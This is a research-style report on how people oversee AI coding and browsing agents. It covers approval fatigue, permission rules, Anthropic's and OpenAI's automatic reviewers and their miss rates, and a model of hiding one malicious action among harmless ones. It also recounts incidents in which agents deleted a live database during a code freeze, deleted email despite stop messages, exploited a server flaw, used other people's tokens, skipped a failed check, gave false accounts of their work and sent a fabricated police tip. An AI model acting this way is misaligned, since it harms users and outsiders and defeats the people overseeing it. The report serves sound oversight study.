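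In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required check, but often they only reran the example or told the agent to look over its own work. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. A participant could have exposed this by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking that the balance was zero. Participants produced evidence that could reveal the agent's mistake in only 35 of the 71 tasks, and they misread it in five of those.

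People who missed a mistake usually didn't realize it. In 34 of 43 such cases, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. A visible failure made them more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed the hidden mistake in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task that had obviously gone wrong, but in only 1 of 11 when one successful task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so this result is tentative.

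These programmers were reviewing finished code, not permission requests, and had several minutes for each task. Someone who glances at a prompt has less information to judge by. One person the researchers interviewed separately said that newer agents such as Codex iterate on their own, so the back-and-forth of copying and pasting is gone and "you do not think".

### Why more prompts can give less safety

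It seems natural that a person who reviews more actions will stop more of the dangerous ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, shows how the opposite could happen. In Turan's model, the probability that a reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on how many requests they have already handled:

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

Here *ℓ* is the number of requests so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number they can handle before tiring. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 requests. The probability of a catch falls to 60% after 45 requests and stays at 20% from 65 onward.

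Turan combined this imaginary reviewer with software that scored 125 agent actions for risk, allowed those with low scores and sent the rest to the reviewer. Sending too few let dangerous actions run without review, while sending too many wore the reviewer out by the time the dangerous ones arrived. With a capacity of 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw 64% of them. Across the three capacities Turan tried, the best share to review was between 64% and 72%.

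An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions as cover when the policy sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer. A policy that sent only 26% kept the reviewer alert enough to catch the malicious action, at least until the attacker had added about 100 harmless ones.

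Turan says this is a modeling result, not a study of people. Because the model assumes that reviewers tire, it was bound to produce a point at which more prompts do harm. Anthropic's testers did get worse after many prompts, which supports that assumption, but the model also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, and the testers were far from it. If people catch only 17% of dangerous commands to begin with, they have much less attention to preserve. However, the model may understate the case for fewer prompts. Two-thirds of its actions were risky enough to deserve review, whereas most real prompts are probably harmless, so removing those would sacrifice little protection.

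There is also some evidence that people habituate when they review agents' work over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests written by coding agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers may have become less critical, but the agents' code may also have improved, or the reviewers may have learned which problems mattered. As with the 97%, the approval rate doesn't show which explanation is correct.

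### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

People who stop approving individual actions may still be supervising. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how Claude Code users change with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for new users.

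Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it runs, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. In its view, people can oversee an agent well without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. This is the best evidence that skipping a prompt isn't always negligent. Wu and colleagues also found that 57% of developers watched an agent's output and intervened when needed.

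Unlike a prompt, an interruption has to come in time to stop an action, and most interruptions don't concern danger. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), then because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic points out that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy made up for it with other safeguards.

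Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models. It estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest.

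Claude made these classifications from the context of each call. Manual checks showed that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figures for human involvement as upper limits. The company also couldn't see whether anyone reviewed the work later, or whether an action was only part of a test.

Based on this study, Anthropic argued against rules that would require a person to approve every action, because they would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the experiments on approval mostly support it. If the 0.8% figure is roughly right, an agent that requested approval only for irreversible actions would do so about once in every 125 tool calls, few enough that a person might read each request. Some other mechanism would have to identify those actions, including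 ones that look harmless on their own, like sending `report.csv`.

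## Automatic approval: rules and classifiers that replace the reviewer

Many Claude Code users did not wait for a better way to pick out the actions that need a person. They got rid of prompts themselves, often with allow rules, which are standing permissions for a class of actions. With the rule `Bash(npm test)`, for example, Claude Code can run a project's tests without asking. (Bash is a program that interprets terminal commands.)

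### How users removed the prompts

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written an allow rule for terminal commands, according to Anthropic, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were much broader than the one for tests. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any command for an interpreter such as Python. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, or only of users with rules, in which case about half did.

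Sixty-two percent of users had clicked "don't ask again" for a terminal command or used the mode that bypasses permissions. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated environments. The figures don't show how many of those sessions, if any, ran in one.

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts excludes actions that ran under an allow rule or with permissions bypassed, because those actions never produced a prompt.

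A rule for Python looks narrower than a rule for everything, but there is little difference in practice. `Bash(python:*)` matches any command that starts with `python`, and the rest of the command can be any program. These two commands both delete the build folder:

```
rm -rf build
python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('build')"
```

Someone with the Python rule would have to approve the first command but not the second. A Python program can also read files, send them over the internet and start other programs. The model may use these abilities without bad intent, simply because Python is convenient. Users who write the rule probably just want to stop approving the same script over and over.

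OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside the company allowed every command beginning with `python`. One user had permanently allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its sandbox and prompts turned off. Such rules matter more in Codex because they let commands run outside the sandbox. OpenAI's user guide, *Auto-review*, recommends precise rules, such as one for `cargo test`, and warns that broad ones often "erase the very boundary" that the user wants to protect.

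### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode on March 24, 2026, as a safer alternative to bypassing permissions. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives the order in which Claude Code handles an action:

1. It applies the user's own rules. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow allow rule usually lets the action run. Auto mode sets aside broad allow rules, such as the one for Python, until the user leaves the mode.
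2. It allows most actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder. The exceptions include a few protected files, such as Claude Code's own settings.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, which is a second model. This includes most terminal commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

Anthropic lets project edits through because the user can review them later with version control. It sets aside the broad rules because the commands that can do the most damage would otherwise bypass the classifier.

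The classifier judges an action by its likely effect and by what the user asked for, so it can block an action even if it would help with the task. In an example Anthropic based on a real incident, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster of computers and tried to delete it. The classifier should block this, because the user had not identified that job and it might have belonged to someone else. In another incident, an agent that couldn't log in to a service began searching the computer for other credentials. Those might have worked, but the user had not given the agent permission to use them.

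The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's written instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't read what the tools returned, because a web page or file might contain planted instructions. A separate program scans those results for likely prompt injections, as with computer use. Without the results, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up a job's number or made it up.

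The classifier works in two stages to save time. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans toward blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons at more length and makes the final decision.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code tells the model to look for a safer way to do the job rather than work around the refusal. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval prompts again. In March, Claude Code would end unattended runs at that point because nobody was there to respond. It now skips the blocked action and continues the run instead.

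In the failed build, the classifier would review `rm -rf build`, but its decision is hard to predict because by default it allows ordinary file operations in the project and blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. Claude Code also runs `git status` before such a command to show the classifier any uncommitted work. However, `git status` doesn't normally list files in ignored folders such as `build`, so the classifier might have no more information about the hand-edited settings file than the original chatbot had.

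### The error rates of March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before release:

| Test | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that overreached | Missed the overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send out data | Missed the attempt | 1.8% | 5.7% |

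The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but lets more bad actions through. A rate of 0.4% is one needless block in 250 actions. If the errors were independent, a session with 200 such actions would have a 55% chance of at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.004)²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

After each of these blocks, Claude continues and tries something else, because auto mode would be unusable for long jobs if every block ended the session.

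The 17% miss rate matters more for safety, but it is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases, of which the classifier missed about nine. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%, and even that range assumes the cases are typical. They came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterward, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used its set of overreaching actions to tune the first stage and compare designs, and a classifier often does worse on cases that weren't used to design it.

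In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't clearly agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history. An attentive user has an advantage over the classifier in such cases because they know what they meant.

Anthropic wrote in March that a miss rate of 17% was a substantial improvement for people who had been bypassing permissions, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved every action. It later used the experiment with 1,053 testers to argue that few people are that careful.

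The classifier has changed since March. Anthropic describes a two-week test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against some of the attacks, and Apollo then tried others that Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% figure makes the classifier look somewhat better than it is, because one set contained the attacks that Anthropic had worked on.

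Anthropic also argues that auto mode is "doing real work" by citing Gusto, a payroll software company where about 10% of sessions included a block. But needless blocks could produce the same figure, since at the March error rate a session with only 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block. Particular incidents are more convincing. In one at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes in about 2,000 containers and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

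### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex still works in its sandbox, where nobody reviews individual actions. When an action would go beyond the sandbox, a second Codex agent approves or rejects it in place of the user. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay in the sandbox and 720 need approval. The reviewer approves 713 and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer alternative for four of the seven and stops to ask the user about the other three, so the user is interrupted three times instead of 720.

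| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the second model reviews | Most terminal commands, web requests and changes outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| Whether it sees what tools returned | No | Yes |
| Whether it needs a sandbox | No | Yes |
| What happens after repeated refusals | User gets prompts again after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Codex stops after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

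OpenAI's reviewer can read the tools' results and occasionally look up missing facts, so it has more context than Anthropic's classifier. But reading those results also exposes it to any instructions an attacker has planted in them.

In tests with artificial examples, Auto-review refused 90.3% of overreaching actions. It refused 99.3% of injection attacks that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data, but only 90.2% when OpenAI included other categories, such as destructive deletions. OpenAI thought most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block.

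Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's users had approved. This is good evidence that it rarely blocks requests users would approve, but weaker evidence that its decisions are right, because users approve nearly everything and some of those requests may have deserved a refusal.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. OpenAI's red teams found ways to mislead it into approving commands. It also would not reliably stop a model that was deliberately hiding its intentions, because the model could make its requests look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check.

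### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval using Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model rated how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Serious harm meant something at least as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database.

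The published percentages describe only flagged sessions, so they don't show that auto mode more than halves the risk. Anthropic doesn't say what share of all sessions its systems flagged in each mode. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each contained serious harm. If Anthropic's systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the results would match the published percentages (63/1,000 = 6.3% and 63/2,625 = 2.4%) even though the two modes were equally dangerous.

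The numbers in this example are invented, and there may be no such difference in flagging. If there is one, it could also go the other way, and auto mode would then be even safer than the comparison suggests. But users also chose their own mode, and those who follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves will use manual approval for the work where a mistake does the most damage. To separate the effect of the mode from that of the work, Anthropic would have to assign the mode at random and count harm across all sessions.

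### The injection test of July 2026

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test prompt injection in Claude Code and Codex as they stood on July 17, 2026. Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts per model. A successful attack could have led to irreversible harm, such as stolen data or financial fraud.

| Models | Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
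|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, on average | Permissions bypassed | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access, without review | 19.03% |

The second row suggests that this result is due mostly to the models, although Anthropic presents it as evidence for auto mode. If that row's average covers the same three models, only about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded with permissions bypassed, which left almost no attacks for the classifier to stop. With Auto-review, the number of successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 137 to 42, or by about 70%. The test therefore shows a clearer benefit from OpenAI's reviewer than from Anthropic's, even though Claude Code did better overall.

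If the attempts were independent, no successes in 720 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. But ten tries at the same scenario are not really independent, and if each of the 72 scenarios is counted as a single attempt, the limit is closer to 4%.

The comparison between the two companies also has weaknesses. Anthropic paid for the test. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7. It also used its own browser connection, which lacked safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic build into theirs. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results. Willison would "love to believe" that Anthropic has solved prompt injection for Claude Code, but he wants more independent confirmation and doubts that any version of auto mode could stop certain attacks involving malicious packages.

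### From an option to the default

Auto mode began as a research preview for customers on Anthropic's Team plan and became available to all Claude Code users on July 10, 2026. From August 14, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode by default (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). Users who had already chosen another mode kept it, though Claude Code might prompt them once to switch.

Enterprise customers and developers who paid for Claude by usage still had to turn auto mode on, which gave their administrators time to review the change. This distinction had largely disappeared by late September. According to Anthropic, auto mode is the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described that version's default on September 28. Organizations can still choose a different default or turn auto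 mode off.

On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's Chrome extension now has three modes: Manual, Auto and Skip. Skip checks nothing. Auto is the default in the extension's panel for Cowork.

The extension of automatic approval to other apps goes beyond the published evidence. Anthropic says that its August data is only about Claude Code, where most users are programmers and can often restore a file with Git, whereas an email has no version history to restore. People may also review office tasks better than terminal commands. In Yan's experiment, people who decided on every action did much better with everyday tasks than Anthropic's testers did with terminal commands. The two tests are too different to compare precisely, but the case for replacing the person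 looks weaker for everyday tasks.

Anthropic also has commercial reasons to prefer auto mode. Its *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Among the business customers who adopted it, people using auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests, though those who choose auto mode may already be the heaviest users. Anthropic also stopped charging most subscribers for the classifier's work, which removed one reason to avoid auto mode.

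### Should a person have to approve actions?

The change of default is part of a wider dispute about whether agents should need human approval. In its February 2026 study of agents' autonomy, Anthropic argued that requiring approval for every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. It wanted rules to focus instead on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively.

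Others want people to keep more control. Mitchell and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper, which Anthropic's study cites, that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, because the risk grows with autonomy. Their argument doesn't require a prompt for every terminal command. A study by Choudhuri and colleagues, which Salerno and colleagues summarize, found that developers wanted clear limits on an AI system's authority and wanted to keep control of consequential decisions.

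The interviews and survey that Salerno and colleagues published in October 2026 show what practitioners will let an agent access or do. Almost all survey respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access. But 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 58.9% said the same about email and other personal information. Most (69.2%) were less willing to allow deletion, and 23.4% ruled it out. Respondents were also less likely (67.3%) to approve a request that didn't fit the task.

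Few of them wanted to approve every action. 22.4% refused to give blanket permission, half set limits in advance, and 40.2% let agents run with little active monitoring. Their behavior also depended on circumstances. One interviewee described their approach as "I'm not going to read anything" when they had three hours left to deliver some work.

Auto mode's classifier uses some of the same criteria as these practitioners, such as whether an action is reversible and whether it fits the request. But the user doesn't set most of the policy and may not notice when it changes. In March, for instance, the classifier blocked agents from pushing changes directly to a project's main branch, but by August it allowed routine pushes. Anthropic also added many new blocks during this period, so the policy didn't simply loosen. Still, someone who relied on the original block could have lost it through an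 ordinary software update.

It can also be hard to learn why the classifier made a decision. In most sessions, Claude receives only the words "Blocked by classifier", though the user can see which actions it blocked and retry them by hand. In a comparison of five commercial agents cited by Salerno and colleagues, Michael and Roesner found that users often had to choose between burdensome approvals and automatic decisions with little transparency.

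One interviewee refused several of Codex's requests, after which Codex stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusal. Automatic review makes this situation more common, because the agent is supposed to look for another route after each block. OpenAI tries to address this by telling the agent not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. This instruction is close to the distinction Salerno and colleagues recommend between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach, but it works only if the agent follows it.

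Claude Code users can keep control of particular actions in auto mode. An "ask" rule can make Claude Code request approval before every push or pull request. Organizations can require the same for some connected services. Users can also tell Claude not to push anything, and the classifier will treat this as a reason to block a push. But Claude Code may drop that message when it shortens a long conversation to save space, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

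Auto mode therefore allows the arrangement that many practitioners want, but users have to set up most of it themselves. By default, a consequential action that the classifier approves usually runs without the user seeing it first. The other main safeguard is that Claude may stop and ask. In its February study, Anthropic called such stops an important kind of oversight. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and 11% of the stops were to get approval before acting. But auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, which weakens this safeguard when the user has also given up approval prompts.

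The evidence against approving every action doesn't show that people would be poor at reviewing a few important ones. Anthropic's experiment used a stream of routine prompts, and half the requests in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe, so neither settles the question. A better test would give people only a few prompts over a normal working week, nearly all harmless and each about something that matters in their own work.

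Willison agrees with Anthropic that a classifier is better than constant approval prompts, but he would rather give agents no access to data or tools that could cause harm, so that less depends on who reviews their actions.

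## Accidents after the person left the execution step

Agents already have access to much that they could damage. Zhong and colleagues, who built YoloFS, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. These reports are the best systematic evidence on such accidents, though they can't show how common the accidents are.

### 290 reports of misused files

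Most of the reports (205) came from GitHub issue lists, where programmers report faults in software. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blogs (18) and the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of security flaws (11). The reports cover 13 agents, including Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

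Of the 290 reports, a little over half (158) were classified as incidents, meaning that somebody had suffered confirmed harm. Another 49 were exploits, in which someone had demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 were weaknesses, or flaws with no demonstrated harm. The figures on consequences combine the incidents and exploits, 207 reports in all.

Agents overwrote files in 44% of these reports, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project folder. In one report, an agent trying to fix a missing header, the same kind of file that the OpenSSL error named, removed the entire toolchain, the set of programs needed to build anything.

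In reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% of the losses were permanent, completely (23%) or in part (17%). Another 31% were easy to reverse, for example with Git, and 29% took substantial effort. People are probably more likely to report a permanent loss than one they easily reversed, so the 40% is likely too high for accidents in general.

In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, it continued as if nothing had happened. In 21% it recognized the damage and apologized, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. Someone who copies by hand has to paste the output back into the chat, so they at least see it. In the study, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, but 8% never did. Security researchers supplied the reports of harm that users never noticed, which typically involve stolen credentials.

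### Overlapping causes

Zhong and colleagues then looked for causes in all 290 reports, and allowed each report to have several:

| Source of the problem | Reports | Main failures |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56), prompt injection (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Guardrails that failed (147), rules that were too rigid (130) |
| User's review | 105 | Automatic approval (80), uninformative prompts (31) |

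The three totals add up to 491, so the average report involves 1.7 of the three sources. For instance, one Cursor user turned off deletion protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The model chose the wrong files, but it could delete them only because the user had removed the protection, which had been getting in the way of ordinary work.

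The 80 reports of automatic approval, 28% of the total, are the clearest examples of a person leaving the execution step. Some of these users had turned on a "YOLO mode" that lets every action run without a prompt. In the 31 reports with uninformative prompts, a person was still there but couldn't tell what they were approving. Zhong and colleagues showed how easily this happens when they asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex requested approval for a script that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched the result. It also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, which can change almost any text file.

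Copying by hand would have prevented some of the model's mistakes more reliably than others. In 76 reports the model pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files that the user wanted to archive or rename. Anyone who knows what `rm` does has a fair chance of catching that. But one agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory instead, because an unquoted `~` in a terminal means the home directory. An experienced programmer might spot this in time, though a beginner would probably paste the command.

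### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application by describing it to Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies.

Lemkin published screenshots in which the agent admitted running a command without permission and explained that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty. The admission fits what happened, but the explanation is weak evidence of why the agent ran the command, because a model explaining an action afterward produces a plausible story. The same agent was wrong about something easier to check. It told Lemkin that the database could not be restored, but he tried anyway and restored it.

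Letting Lemkin choose whether to run the command is the check that would most clearly have stopped this. With copy-paste execution, the command would have run only if he ran it himself. He might not have understood it, but he wouldn't have needed to, because the right response to any command during a freeze was not to run it. Limiting the agent's access would also have helped, since it was working on the application's development but could reach the data that the live application used.

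Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This separation limits the agent's access, so it works however the model interprets an empty query. Masad also promised a planning mode in which users could only chat with the agent, much like the chatbots of 2022.

### OpenClaw and the instruction to wait

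Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, had a similar experience in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. According to Yue's posts on X, the agent had been told to go through an inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and wait for confirmation before acting.

This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was much larger, and reading it used up the space for the conversation, so the software replaced earlier parts of the conversation with a summary. By Yue's account, the instruction to wait was lost in the process. The agent started deleting email and kept going when Yue sent messages from a phone telling it to stop. Yue had to run to the computer to shut the program down.

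With copy-paste execution, Yue would not have needed the instruction, because a chatbot can only make suggestions. Yue would have read them and chosen which to follow, and this would have prevented the deletions. Even if Yue had followed the suggestions carelessly, deleting email by hand is slow enough that the losses would have been limited and Yue would not have had to run to stop them.

Karnofsky had expected people to stop reviewing particular steps once those steps had clearly proved reliable. Yue did something like this. The weeks of testing were evidence that the agent followed the instruction in a small inbox, but they showed little about how it would behave in a large one, because the inbox's size caused the failure.

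The messages from the phone failed for a related reason. They were just more text for the model to read and could not halt the program. Experienced Claude Code users may rely on interruptions instead of approvals, but an interruption protects them only if it reaches the harness.

Accidents like Yue's have happened with other products too. Zhong and colleagues found 38 reports in which a model ignored an instruction and 28 in which the instruction had dropped out of its context, with some reports in both groups. They point out that a better model alone can't solve the second problem, because it can't follow an instruction it no longer has.

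### Anthropic's internal log

Lemkin and Yue chose to publish their accidents, which were dramatic, but a company's private records are likely to include more ordinary ones. In March 2026, Anthropic gave a few examples from its log of agents misbehaving in internal use. Claude had deleted branches from a shared copy of a project after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub credential to an internal computing cluster, and attempted migrations (changes to the structure of the data) on a live database.

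Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning that the model understood the goal but took initiative the user would not have approved. It distinguishes this from an honest mistake, such as believing that a shared resource is only for testing. A user who copies and pastes commands can often recognize when one goes beyond what they asked for, but they may share the model's honest mistake and run the command anyway.

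Anthropic also adapted some incidents into examples of what auto mode should block. In one, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", and Claude found the matching branches on the remote server and tried to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Someone reading the command carefully could notice that it targeted the remote branches, but could easily miss this when tired.

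The GitHub credential would have been better protected if the model had not had access to it. The engineer would then have had to find the credential and upload it to the cluster by hand, which is hard to do without noticing.

In a third example, a check failed before a deployment, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Programmers under pressure do this too, and one who saw a chatbot suggest the option might have welcomed it. Having to copy the command would have made the decision to skip the check visible and the programmer clearly responsible for it, but the deployment could well have gone ahead anyway.

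### Forms, tokens and a false police tip

Seven months later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gave a fuller account of actions that affected outsiders. It describes four kinds of behavior by models on real websites: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool for fetching pages. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

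Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the report at length. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a scientific tool it needed on a university's site. It found a script on the server that returned any file on request, used it to get the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and ran commands through it. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 used working access tokens from the settings file of a local government's property map to query the map's server directly.

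Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The token cases also show a limit to the access check. A person who copies by hand protects their own passwords by never giving them to the model, but here Claude found other people's credentials exposed. Having a person control what the model reads would have been better protection, because Claude could then have used those tokens only if the person had opened the settings file and pasted it into the chat.

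The false police tip came from an automated process that had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, 2026, the process reached a page about an unsolved murder on a site run by the Philadelphia police. Claude filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a perpetrator. Claude left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

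ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic's instructions to the model prohibited purchases, logins, new accounts, personal data and destructive submissions, but not sending a form. In the OpenClaw case, the user had stated the right rule and the software lost it, but here whoever wrote the rule hadn't thought of a tip line. A model that executes its own instructions can take any action that the author of such a list forgot to prohibit, whereas under copy-paste execution a person still had to decide to take it.

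A person who read the tip and could choose whether to send it would almost certainly have stopped it. Anyone can see, without technical knowledge, that they shouldn't send invented evidence to homicide detectives, and a form with a few sentences is much easier to judge than a terminal command. However, nobody would have paid a person to perform made-up tasks on random web pages one at a time, so the process probably wouldn't have existed without automation.

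Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes another case involving forms, in which Claude submitted them on a government site that Anthropic hasn't named instead of stopping before submission. This seems closer to the Replit case, since the model went past the point where it should have stopped.

### From July 18 to October 7

The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Police officials did not explain why, so it is unclear whether their filter detected something suspicious or caught the tip by chance. They found no sign of a breach, but they objected to an AI system posing as a person who knew something about a killing, and called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

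Most of the delay was in detection. Police say that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, after 72 days, and told them on October 7, nine days later. Anthropic reports that it shared the finding on October 8, after completing its technical review. Nobody at the company had seen the tip when Claude sent it, and the police could not ask who had written it because the contact fields were blank. The responsibility check failed here, since at least one person would have known about the tip on July 18 if an employee had typed it.

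Anthropic shut down the process and added a validation step for future tests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic also cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. The newspaper lists the White House among the affected organizations, but Anthropic's report says only that the company briefed the White House.

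Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic built tools that blocked all the described cases in testing. This was an easy test, since the company already knew what those cases looked like. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

### Instructions and gates

Lemkin, Yue and Anthropic had all told a model what not to do. Such an instruction is text in the model's input, and it works only if it stays there and the model interprets it correctly and follows it. A gate is a limit that software outside the model enforces between the tool call and its execution. Of the two versions of the email program described earlier, only the one with `if user_approves()` has a gate. It waits for the user's answer even if the instruction to ask is no longer in the model's input.

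Each of the cases had a plausible gate:

| Case | What the model had to go on | A gate that could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Change nothing during the freeze | No write access to the live database |
| OpenClaw | Suggest, then wait for approval | Permission to read email but not delete it |
| Old branches | "Clean up old branches" | A prompt before any deletion on the server |
| Police tip | A list of prohibited actions that omitted forms | A block on sending forms to outside sites |

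Blocking forms is a blunt rule, like the GET-only limit on ChatGPT's first browser, and it would also block many useful tasks. But a process that visits random pages doesn't need to send any particular form.

A restriction has to cover every way the agent could get the same result. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the harness restricted its own file tools, but the agent could still take the forbidden action through the terminal. Similarly, a prompt before `delete_email` would not protect Yue's email if the agent could run a script that deleted it another way. Removing the agent's permission to delete email at the account level is more reliable, because deletion then fails whichever method the agent uses.

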